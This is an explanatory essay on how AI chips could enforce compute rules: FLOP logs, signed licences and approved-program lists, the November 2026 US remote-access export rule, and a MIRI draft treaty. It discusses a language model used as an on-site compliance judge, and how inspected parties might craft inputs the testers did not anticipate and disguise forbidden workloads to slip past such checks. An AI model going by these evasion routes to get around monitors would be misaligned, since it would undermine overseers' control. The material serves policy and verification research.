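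The guarantee processor also has to confirm that the declarations are true. If it trusts the accelerator to follow instructions, it can read the kernels, the small programs that the accelerator receives. Otherwise it can recompute a random sample of the results. If it checks a fraction $p$ of operations, the chance that $m$ false declarations all escape is

$$(1-p)^m$$

Suppose it rechecks one operation in 1,000 and the chip runs 10 kernels a second. A developer who misdeclared every kernel would make 5,000 false declarations in just over eight minutes, with about a 0.7 percent chance that none was checked.

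Rechecking works best if the same calculation always gives the same answer. Different chips and software round numbers differently, so auditors have had to accept approximate matches. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reports that inference can be reproduced exactly, even on a different Nvidia chip, if the auditor has the right information about the original set-up. The method does not cover training.

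The record of a large cluster is bulky. Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip runs about 10 kernels a second and that each takes about 1 KB to describe:

$$10 \times 1\text{ KB} = 10\text{ KB per second per chip}$$

$$10\text{ KB per second} \times 100{,}000\text{ chips} = 1\text{ GB per second}$$

One chip's record is manageable at 864 MB a day, but the whole cluster's record grows by 86 TB a day, or about 7,800 TB over a 90-day training run. No single guarantee processor could hold all of that, so each would have to analyse its own part and pass on a summary, perhaps every time the developer saved the model.

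For a compute cap, the log of FLOP counts is that summary, and each chip's count is meaningful on its own. Compliance with a ban on reinforcement learning is much harder to summarise, because the forbidden loop exists only in the links between operations on different chips, and a short summary could easily leave those links out.

Fixed logic could record and recheck operations, because AI chips perform a fairly small range of them and a signed library could describe nearly all of that range. Interpreting the graph is harder. Code that looked for backward passes and updates might recognise today's training methods, but it would need rewriting when developers changed their methods.

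If a developer is willing to let inspectors examine its work, the chip doesn't need to do nearly as much. It would store hashes of its memory at random moments. The developer would later have to produce memory contents that matched the hashes, along with the code and data that led from each one to the next. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the evidence could stay on site unless an incident occurred, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or reach regulators only after a delay that protected trade secrets. Skilled engineers would then have to spend time interpreting it.

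### Restricting the software

A regulator could also limit what developers can make the chip do. Developers usually program AI chips through a framework, a software package such as PyTorch that supplies ready-made functions. In Petrie and Aarne's version, the chip would accept work only through an approved framework. An inference framework might offer one function that loads a model and another that generates output. A training framework could take the model's size as a required input and reject any model above a limit. A framework meant to exclude training could not offer general matrix multiplication, because developers could use it to write their own training code.

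The chip only has to verify the framework's signature and refuse kernels from anywhere else, much as it already does with firmware. But the whole framework becomes part of the trusted computing base. Petrie and Aarne consider adapting PyTorch easier than starting afresh, but code that was never meant to be secure may have weaknesses. Researchers who needed a function the framework lacked would have to wait for a new signed version.

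An approved list is stricter still, because it names the exact programs and models that may run:

```
when the owner asks to run program C on model M:
    if hash(C) is not in approved_programs:    refuse
    if hash(M) is not in approved_models:      refuse
    load M so that C can read it but not change it
    run C
```

The issuer updates both lists by signing new ones, as it does for the servers in a proximity lock. The lists are small, since 10,000 approved models take up only 320 KB at 32 bytes per hash. Checking a model requires reading all of it, but a circuit could hash the model as it loads, which takes about eight seconds for a 1 TB model over a 128 GB/s link. For a model spread over many chips, the issuer could sign a hash for each part. An approved program must not run code that the user supplies, because the user could then run any workload through it.

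The list would burden both owners and the issuer. Changing a single parameter changes a model's hash, so every fine-tuned version needs its own approval. A cloud company whose 500 customers each updated a model once a month would need 6,000 approvals a year. The issuer would need grounds for each approval, but developers would not want to hand over their parameters. IFP's proposal could help, because a chip could run the safety test locally and attest that a model with a given hash had passed. The list does not restrict how people use an approved model.

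### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, rules out a program that reads any code a developer submits and always reports correctly whether it is allowed. A regulator therefore cannot rely on such a program to avoid these restrictions. Under the theorem, no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not, and the theorem does not cover properties of how a program's text looks.

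No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever output a trained model. If one could, it would also reveal whether any program P ever finishes. We could write a program Q that runs P to the end, discards the result, then trains a model and outputs it. Q would output a trained model exactly when P finishes, so the checker's answer about Q would also settle whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine that for every program.

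The theorem applies to scanning unrestricted code before it runs. Petrie and Aarne call its relevance to AI workloads unclear, and there are good reasons to doubt that it matters much. The theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory and running time, which no chip has. A checker can also reject any program it cannot classify, though this would block some lawful work.

A log of the operations performed avoids the theorem. Where a program could have taken several paths, the log records the one it took, so the checker examines a finite list instead of every possible behaviour. The chip can stop when a forbidden operation appears, but it cannot guarantee beforehand that none will. An approved list also avoids the theorem, because the chip checks only whether the program's text matches an entry. People still have to judge each program before signing it, but they can reject any they do not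 understand. A framework that allows no data-dependent loops accepts only programs that end after a known number of steps, so a checker can examine every step.

### A language model as the judge

Some categories of workload are too loosely defined to list and change too much for a fixed test to identify. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a large language model could classify these workloads at the developer's own site, either on the monitored chips or on separate secure hardware. It would check kernel logs and usage statistics, and look for attempts to disguise forbidden work. Because the model would run locally, the developer could be confident that its data was not leaving the site.

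A language model could use evidence that a classifier of power readings cannot, such as whether the submitted code matches the recorded traffic. It could work from a written description of the forbidden category, so a regulator could revise the rule without collecting thousands of new recordings. Inspectors could also recheck old logs with a better model. Petrie and Aarne think this would deter developers who care about being caught, since a disguised workload that passes inspection today might be detected next year.

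The model's errors would be hard to audit, partly because the privacy that makes it attractive also keeps outsiders from seeing the evidence they would need to recheck a verdict. Exact recomputation of the kind Cankaya describes could prove that a given model produced a given verdict from given inputs, but not that the verdict was right. An auditor also cannot find the rule by reading the model's parameters, as they could by reading the few lines of code in a licence check.

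That leaves testing. If a model makes no errors in $n$ independent tests, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about $3/n$, so showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free tests. That result holds only for cases like those tested. The party under inspection supplies the code and logs that the model reads, and has an incentive to produce cases that the testers did not think of. The tests would have to be rerun after each update to the model, and under a treaty the rival parties would have to agree on the model as well as the rule.

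### Which restrictions fit fixed logic

| Restriction | Check with fixed logic | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved models | Signed list of model hashes | Freedom to modify a model without approval |
| Inference but no training | Inference-only framework, or a list of approved programs | Freedom to run other code |
| No training above a size without a test | Compute log and signed test certificates | Time spent waiting for tests |
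| No reinforcement learning | List of approved training programs, with gaps | Freedom to write new training code |

A rule that allows only approved models is the easiest for a chip to apply. A rule that allows inference but not training is nearly as easy if owners accept a restricted framework. Such a framework may be reasonable for a company that only sells access to finished models, but not for a university whose researchers write their own code. If owners must be free to run anything, the chip would need a classifier or an updatable program that interprets the compute graph. Experiments so far support using a classifier's output to prompt an inspection, but not to halt a chip.

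The safety-test rule combines the compute log with the licence check. Suppose the chips halt at $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer saves the model, a tester examines it, and the issuer signs a certificate that contains the model's hash and raises the cap to $3 \times 10^{25}$. The chips resume until they reach the new cap. Training changes the model, so each certificate covers only the saved version, and the gap between caps determines how much more training a model can get before its next test. Testers can replace their tests without changing the chip's logic, unless the chip itself has to run them.

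A ban on reinforcement learning is the hardest of the four because the category has no clear boundary. A developer who trains only on the best of a model's own samples is using scores to guide the training, but the training program may be identical to one for ordinary fine-tuning, so a list of approved programs would allow it. To detect it, chips would have to trace where the training data came from, and someone would have to decide whether the method counts as reinforcement learning. New training methods could change what counts, so this rule needs updatable programs or a classifier, unless regulators replace it with a simpler rule. The same problem could arise with any category defined by a model's purpose, such as the recommender systems that the US export rule of November 2026 excludes.

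## How much of the November 2026 US export rule could a chip apply?

The exclusion for recommender systems comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which applies straight away while the agency collects comments. The rule puts duties on exporters, data centres and chip factories, and does not require any chip to enforce them. But its main control concerns what data centres do with chips after they buy them, and an on-chip check might help enforce that.

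### What the rule controls

Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced US AI chips, but until this rule they could apparently rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began selling computing time to Chinese customers. BIS argues that rented chips could train models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

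Under the new section 744.24 of the US export regulations, a supplier needs an export licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives covered companies more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts serving covered companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs an export licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this requirement applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain an export licence.

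A separate control requires an export licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States. The rule also tightens the conditions under which factories may make advanced chips for foreign designers. Factories and officials have to settle whether those conditions are met before a chip is in use, so the chip could not help apply them.

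### The clauses one by one

| Clause | Fact needed | Who has it | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | TPP of every chip serving covered companies | Chipmaker (TPP); data centre (which chips serve whom) | Comparison |
| One data centre or linked data centres | Whether separate sites work as one | Operators of the sites | Judgement |
| Headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country | Who owns and controls the customer | Customer; company registers | Judgement, then a list |
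| Direct or indirect access | Who receives the results of the customer's work | Customer and its own customers | Judgement |
| Commercial recommender systems excluded | What the system is for; whether BIS has a report on it | Customer; BIS | Judgement, then a list |
| Five destination countries | Where the chip is going | Exporter; after delivery, a location check | List |
| US-headquartered recipients exempt if the supplier reports | Recipient's ultimate parent; whether the supplier filed its reports | Recipient; supplier and BIS | Judgement, then a list |
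| Supplier's knowledge | What the supplier knew or had good reason to suspect | Supplier's staff and files | Judgement |

Where the table shows a judgement, a person has to decide first, and the chip can only receive the answer as a signed statement.

### Working out the threshold

The chip in the earlier examples has a TPP of 16,000, so

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16{,}000} = 750$$

The rule applies only above the threshold. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,824 and puts the limit at 758 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a press estimate of about 750 chips for the H100 or its successor, the H200.

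The threshold limits speed, so it doesn't cap the size of a model. At full speed, 750 example chips would take about five months to perform $10^{25}$ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than four years to perform $10^{26}$. A company willing to wait could therefore train quite a large model without anyone needing an export licence.

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally rescinds, would have let a supplier ship up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to one recipient as a low-volume order, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The two figures are hard to compare because the old one limited yearly shipments and the new one limits the computing that a data centre makes available to covered companies.

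A second numerical test comes from an older rule, section 744.23, which BIS maintains already required an export licence where a covered company used more than 50 percent of a data centre's computing remotely. Each test is a one-line comparison, but the two can give different answers. A covered company that uses 400 of a site's 600 example chips has 6,400,000 TPP but two-thirds of the total, so it fails the older test and passes the new one. If it used 2,000 chips at a site with 10,000, it would have 32,000,000 TPP and a 20 percent share, so it would pass the older test and fail the new one.

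### One data centre, many customers

The sum is harder to define when customers rent chips at different times. Suppose two covered companies each rent 600 example chips for 12 hours a day, one from midnight to noon and the other from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Their rentals overlap for four hours a day.

| How the data centre counts | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company separately, at its busiest | 600 | 9,600,000 | No |
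| Both companies together, at their busiest | 1,200 | 19,200,000 | Yes |
| Both companies together, averaged over the day | 600 | 9,600,000 | No |

TPP measures speed, and the threshold specifies no time period, which suggests counting the TPP in use at the busiest moment. Lawyers' wording differs on whether to add the companies' access together. WilmerHale describes the sum as the access that "companies within the IFR's scope receive", while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) refers to access for "a company". Adding it together seems the safer reading, since otherwise a data centre could serve any number of Chinese companies with 750 chips each.

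Once BIS had settled how to count, a data centre could stay within the threshold without any chip adding up TPP. Chips would need a signed pass, valid for an hour, for each customer they served, and whoever issued the passes would keep the total:

```
issuer, when asked for a pass for chip c and customer u:
    if u is a covered company and
       TPP already in use by covered companies + c.TPP > 12,000,000:   refuse
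    sign a pass naming c, u's public key and an expiry time

chip, when given work:
    if the pass fails the usual licence checks:      lock
    if pass.customer_key did not sign the work:      refuse
```

The chip's part in enforcing the rule is a time-limited licence with one extra field. A data centre with 10,000 chips would need 240,000 passes a day, or about three a second. The issuer would also learn every customer's identity, which cloud companies would dislike. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to covered companies from the rest. An operator that did so could replace the passes with a signed list of the chips set aside for those companies.

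Neither method works well when customers share a chip, since one chip may process requests from dozens of companies at once. Suppose 5,000 example chips run a chatbot and covered companies send 10 percent of the requests. Those companies have 8,000,000 TPP if access is measured by use, which is under the threshold, but all 80,000,000 if it is measured by what they can reach. The chips could label requests and record each customer's share, but someone would still have to decide which figure counts as access.

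Linked data centres count as one if they share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". Two sites that each devote 400 example chips to covered companies provide 6,400,000 TPP each, or 12,800,000 if they count as one. As with clusters, a chip can measure its traffic, but a person has to decide whether the sites meet that condition.

### Who the customer is

The pass depends on the issuer having already determined whether `u` is a covered company. The last step is easy because the list of countries is short. The Vanguard USA reports that Country Group D:5 has 22 members, so the list has 23 entries with Macau added. The list can change. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed Cambodia effective 3 February 2026, after the State Department lifted its arms embargo on the country. Only the issuer would need the new list.

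Finding the right country to look up is much harder. A customer might be a Singapore company owned by a Cayman Islands holding company whose own parent is in Shenzhen. Suppliers must find out whether people or companies in a listed country own the customer, directly or indirectly, and control seems to count as well as ownership (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Two investigators could read the same shareholder agreement and disagree about who controls the company.

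The clause on indirect access extends further, to the customer's own customers. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that it covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a covered company, takes part in such training or supplies the covered company with models. Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 1,000 example chips to a Singapore company, which trains a model and then sells it to a firm in Beijing. The chips could verify the Singapore company's signature on every job, but they could not detect the sale, which the company might not decide to make until the training was over. A pass could include the customer's signed promise not to do this, which would give BIS something to enforce against the customer if the promise turned out to be false.

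### What the system is for

The control does not apply if the data centre provides the computing only for a "commercial recommender system" and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. According to WilmerHale, the rule defines such a system as a tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The definition excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. A system that ranks shoes for an online shop's customers should qualify. A system that ranks clips for a video app probably would not qualify if it also writes captions.

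A chip cannot detect what a model was designed for. An approved list, like the one in the previous section, would help with the second half of the definition, because the chips set aside for a recommender could then run nothing else. Officials would still have to judge whether the program was a recommender system. An owner who retrained the model daily would also need a new signature each time.

BIS would have a record of receiving the report, so a reference number in the pass would be enough to confirm this. The number would not show whether the report was accurate.

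### Countries and US recipients

The five-country control is the part of the rule that a chip could come closest to applying alone. The list of countries is short, and the Secretary of Commerce can add to it (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). A location check could reveal that a chip sold for use in Japan was in Thailand, as long as the chip responded to the check.

The exemption does depend on ownership. A chip in Malaysia needs no export licence if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to the National Law Review, the report covers the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product and its export classification, its TPP, the quantity and the date. A chip could sign a statement of its own model and TPP, but the supplier would have to fill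 in the rest from its records.

US ownership does not exempt a company from the data-centre control. An American cloud company with a site in Singapore could receive its chips without an export licence but later need one because of the customers it took on.

The arrangement for the United Arab Emirates is simpler. Exports of advanced chips there also need licences, unless the transaction involves only entities that BIS has approved in advance, according to Holland & Knight. BIS has already decided which entities to approve and published its decisions, so a chip could store those entities' public keys and refuse work from anyone else.

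### What the supplier knew

All the data-centre duties on suppliers depend on what the supplier knows. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that knowledge under US export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot escape these duties by avoiding certainty. Investigators have to work out from emails and files what a sales manager suspected on the day of the sale, when the chip was probably still in a warehouse.

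A chip could use the logic of one part of the clause. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Missing information therefore counts against the supplier, just as a missing licence stops a chip. BIS could require each chip to hold a current signed statement that the operator had screened its customers, and the chip would lock when the statement expired.

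Under the current rule, the supplier asks its questions before the sale. If no export licence is needed, it must also warn the buyer that serving covered companies above the threshold later would require one. After that, the supplier has no reliable way to find out whether the data centre has changed its customers. An expiring statement would require the operator to repeat its answer every month or so. Each answer would name the chips it covered, so that auditors could compare it with bills and access records.

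A data-centre operator that would lie to its supplier could also lie in the signed statement. The chip makes a false statement easier to trace and an outdated one harder to leave in place. A screening firm could sign instead of the operator, but it would read the same company registers and ask the customers the same questions.

### Support, objections and the comment period

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) defends the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around shipment limits by renting computers in third countries. The House of Representatives showed support for this aim in January 2026, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*).

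That bill has not become law, which WilmerHale sees as a weakness, and the firm doubts whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. A successful legal challenge would probably most affect the duties on operators after delivery, which are the ones where a chip could be most useful.

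Lawyers who advise chip suppliers and data centres have other complaints. Holland & Knight describes a "significant new compliance burden" on everyone from chip designers to cloud providers. The lawyers object most to BIS's claim that the 50 percent test has applied since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about past deployments contestable, and the National Law Review mocks the idea that companies had been breaking a rule that did not expressly mention rented computing. BIS has told companies that have broken the rule to report themselves.

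Chipmakers would probably also resist building the rule into their products. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed "untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" for location, and those mechanisms would be simpler than the passes described above.

BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests raising the threshold and the way operators must add up computing across sites. If BIS changed the threshold, the issuer of the passes would need to update one number. Adding a measurement period would be almost as easy, since the issuer could keep an hourly record, and it would resolve the example of the two companies with overlapping shifts. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) lists other gaps: how BIS will weigh applications case by case, the details of the recommender exclusion, and what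 happens to a data centre that applies for an export licence but does not receive one within the 90 days.

The last gap may still be open when the 90 days run out, four weeks after comments close. An official could let a data centre keep running while its application was pending and deal with the case later. If chips enforced the rule, BIS would have to decide in advance whether they should lock on the 91st day.

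## How much of a draft AI treaty could chips apply?

No treaty limiting AI compute is in force, and current diplomacy aims at much less. After a summit in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* think the talks might produce a system of incident notices, but do not expect them to cover AI governance as a whole. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a deal on basic safety measures, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also spoke against global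 AI rules that day.

Two leading AI developers have proposed slowing down by other means. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. One benchmark would be perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

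A chip could time the 14 days, or run a perplexity test and sign the score, but it could not determine whether a researcher meant to improve a future model or whether the monitoring was reliable.

### The MIRI draft

A treaty that limited compute would require chips to do more. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full draft treaty with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can build it safely. The halt might last decades. They concede that the political will does not yet exist and describe their numbers as best guesses.

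| Limit | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | $10^{22}$ FLOP | Training above it needs approval and monitoring |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | $10^{23}$ FLOP | The draft bans further training of an older model above it |
| Strict Threshold | $10^{24}$ FLOP | The draft bans any training run above it |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100s' worth of computing speed, or more than 1,280 GB of chip memory | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

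These limits are far lower than those in current law. The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the compute the draft would allow. Sixteen H100s have an aggregate TPP of 253,184, about 1/47 of the threshold in the November export rule.

The two kinds of limit work together. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would need 7.3 days to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$, so an undeclared group of chips that small could not break the main ban in a practical time. By the same arithmetic, it would reach $10^{23}$ FLOP in 73 days, so it could realistically break the limit on post-training.

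No chip could recognise an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is what the draft treaty ultimately forbids. Article II therefore presumes that anyone who develops AI in breach of the training limits, without authorisation, is trying to build superintelligence. Enforcers can then check FLOP totals, which chips can help to measure, instead of having to prove the developer's purpose.

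### Article by article

| Article | Duty | What a chip could do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Never develop superintelligence | Nothing directly |
| III | Two bodies run the treaty and revise its limits | Apply the revised limits |
| IV | Stay under the training limits; get approval above $10^{22}$ FLOP | Apply the limits, and approvals that people have signed |
| V | Move large clusters into declared facilities | Report its identity and links |
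| VI | Monitor chip factories and sales | Nothing in the factory |
| VII | Verify how owners use declared chips | Apply some limits; report on workloads |
| VIII–IX | Restrict research and check compliance | Nothing |
| X–XII | Inspections, intelligence, disputes and retaliation | Supply evidence |
| XIII | Evaluate models trained with $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Run a test and sign the result |

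A chip could apply the training limits in Article IV using the FLOP log described earlier, if each log entry recorded both the plain number of operations and their 16-bit equivalents. The draft treaty totals each count separately and uses the higher total. Suppose a 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit operations and an 8-bit operation counts as half of one. Ten 8-bit and ten 32-bit operations then make 20 plain operations but 25 equivalents, so the treaty's total is 25. A chip that took the higher figure for each operation would get 30, so it needs to compare the two sums instead.

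Inspectors from the United States and China, both physically present at the site, must approve in writing any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP. A chip could halt at that total until it received a certificate signed by both countries. The treaty's technical body can also authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, in which case the chip would receive a higher signed cap.

The technical body also keeps a whitelist of permitted training techniques. A chip could check a program against a signed list, but many programs can implement one technique, so inspectors would still have to read the code.

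The $10^{23}$ FLOP limit on post-training is harder to apply. It covers any training of a model that existed before the agreement, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP. Many are free to download, and a list of their hashes would miss any altered copy. Chips could instead apply the lower cap by default and allow $10^{24}$ FLOP only when auditors had vouched for all the data loaded. The chips would need two stored caps and a fixed check, but auditors would have much more to do.

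Article VII lets the technical body restrict the bandwidth between chips, their computing speed and the length of the numbers they use. Each restriction is a stored value or a short list.

#### Duties that chips could only report on

Article V requires owners to move every covered cluster into a declared facility within 120 days. A chip could refuse to join a network of more than 16 H100s unless the treaty body had signed the group's membership list. But the draft also covers unconnected servers in the same building. Three servers with eight H100s each count as a covered cluster, and the chips in one server could not detect the other two.

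The draft would also require governments to register their clusters, listing each chip's location, type, serial number and connections, and to update the register at least every 90 days. Chips could sign most of their own entries, but they could not show that the register was complete. A broken chip could not sign anything, yet the draft treats it as working until officials certify its destruction.

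If the technical body decides that it can't verify what some chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and someone has to keep checking that they stay off. A chip without power can't attest to anything, so the checking has to be done by inspectors or with a power meter.

Scher and colleagues do not expect to rely on chips at first. They want inspectors to have continuous physical access, and see consolidation as the only feasible option today short of destroying existing chips. Drawing on CNAS's 2024 estimates, they think on-chip mechanisms good enough to make consolidation unnecessary might take another two to five years to develop. New chips would then have to replace old ones, or owners would have to retrofit the old ones, which they think could take one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips.

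#### Duties that no chip touches

Article VI provides for monitors in the factories that make memory and processors for AI, and allows the treaty's Executive Council to cap annual chip production. Articles VIII and IX restrict research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

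The limits that chips would apply depend heavily on these research restrictions. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, the treaty body would have to cut the $10^{24}$ cap to $10^{22}$ in a little over four years to hold capability steady, and the 16-H100 limit would fall below a single H100 within three years. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Chips could apply each new cap, but the caps would eventually cover consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues do not think governments should monitor.

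This makes the research ban the most important part of the draft for anyone relying on chips, and also the most controversial. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also accept that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers and chips, but they see a greater danger in power concentrating in whoever first built superintelligence.

### A less restrictive proposal

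Al Ramiah and colleagues propose temporarily halting only the largest training runs. Their example limits are an initial ceiling of $10^{25}$ FLOP, ten times MIRI's, and a cluster threshold of $10^{20}$ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. MIRI's cluster threshold is 16 H100s.

Chips would enforce a larger share of this plan. Four of its ten mechanisms operate on the hardware: FLOP caps, offline licences, fixed sets of chips and locks on models. The other six track or restrict the supply of chips and the people who buy them. None of the ten restricts research, so the plan's success depends on how quickly its expert panel can lower the threshold and get the new number onto the chips. The plan would intrude much less on researchers and small data centres than MIRI's draft, but would let AI continue to advance below the ceiling.

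### Rules with several authors

BIS can change its export rule on its own. Parties to a treaty would not trust one another with that power, so their chips would need rules for changing the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes five arrangements for this.

| Arrangement | What the chip needs | Parameter or new logic |
|---|---|---|
| Several states approve each update | List of public keys; number of signatures required | Parameter |
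| Updates expire | Expiry date; clock | Parameter |
| Fewer states can extend an old update | Second, lower number of signatures | Parameter, but signers need a way to prevent cheating |
| Baseline ruleset that always permits some computing | Cluster and bandwidth limits; list of approved models | Fixed logic that no update can remove |
| Limits on future rules | Permitted range or direction for each value | Parameter if the rules are numbers; no general check if they are code |

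#### Approval and vetoes

In the basic scheme, every approver, probably a major state or bloc, must sign each update. Smaller states could share one approver's position. Requiring every signature protects each approver from the others, but new rules are only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept, and each extra approver slows agreement.

The alternative is a vote. If five of seven votes were enough, a state with one vote could not stop the others from signing a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly in that state. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block updates. The chip does the same signature check either way, because a state with several votes holds several keys.

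MIRI's draft gives vetoes to the two initial members of its Executive Council, the United States and China. But its Director-General, who heads the technical body, can change the FLOP thresholds and the cluster limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A chip could handle this with a second stored value:

```
cap = latest cap signed by every Council member
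if the Director-General has signed an emergency cap E
   and E is less than 30 days old:
    cap = E.value
```

The chip would also need a counter to stop a Director-General from re-signing the same change to avoid the 30-day limit. How quickly chips receive a change matters more than the logic here. If chips picked up new values only when they renewed a 30-day licence, the average chip would receive an emergency cap halfway through the cap's 30-day life, so licences would have to be much shorter.

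#### Expiry and extension

Aarne and Petrie suggest that each update should last about three months, or perhaps one month for early versions that may contain bugs. If updates were voluntary, a state could wait until its rivals had installed a stricter ruleset and then be the only one still able to break the new rules. The expiry check is the same as for a time-limited licence. A flexHEG update can contain new code, but the check works the same way for an update that contains only new numbers.

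Because updates would expire, chips everywhere would lock if the approvers failed to agree on the next one. One approver could demand concessions by threatening to block it. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers extend the current update.

If one signature were enough to extend a ruleset, an approver could agree to a stricter one in public and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer ruleset existed. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with three approvers, any two could threaten to withhold an extension from the third. Chips could also attest to the version they were running, though a state might claim that the chips in a secret data centre had been lost in transit. A more ambitious remedy would keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbered its signatures and would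 not sign conflicting ones. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

The problem is worse under MIRI's draft, because its Council has only two members and a majority requires both. The Council could let either member extend an update alone, but that would risk secret extensions. It could instead require both to agree, but then extending an old update would be no easier than agreeing on a new one.

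#### A permanent minimum

A baseline ruleset reduces the threat of lock-out. When an update expires, the chip falls back to restrictive rules that still permit some work, such as any computation in a small cluster with little outside bandwidth, or the use of models that the approvers previously declared safe. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. States that could always fall back on it might accept a voting system without a veto, although Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. They also expect the baseline ruleset to be very difficult to build into early flexHEG devices.

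A chip whose permanent rules guaranteed free use of 16 H100s could not apply a lower limit later. MIRI's limit of 16 looks like a natural baseline for such a guarantee, since the draft leaves smaller groups of chips largely alone, but Scher and colleagues think the limit may have to fall, for example to eight. A regulator therefore has to choose between guaranteeing owners a fixed amount of free use and being able to revise the limit.

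#### Rules about future rules

Approvers might accept a scheme more readily if it ruled out some kinds of future rule. Aarne and Petrie find this technically challenging, because nobody can write a precise test for whether a ruleset unfairly disadvantages a particular state. A ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive, is easier, because owners who aren't forced to update will install only the updates that give them more freedom. But those owners could also refuse security fixes.

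With numerical rules, a chip can enforce a ratchet by refusing any new cap below the current one. It can also enforce a range, for example by rejecting any cluster limit below eight H100s. If an update can contain any code, a chip enforcing a ratchet would have to decide whether the new program permits everything the old one did, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for that. Numerical rules therefore have an advantage in a treaty between rivals, because they let the parties check promises about future rules.

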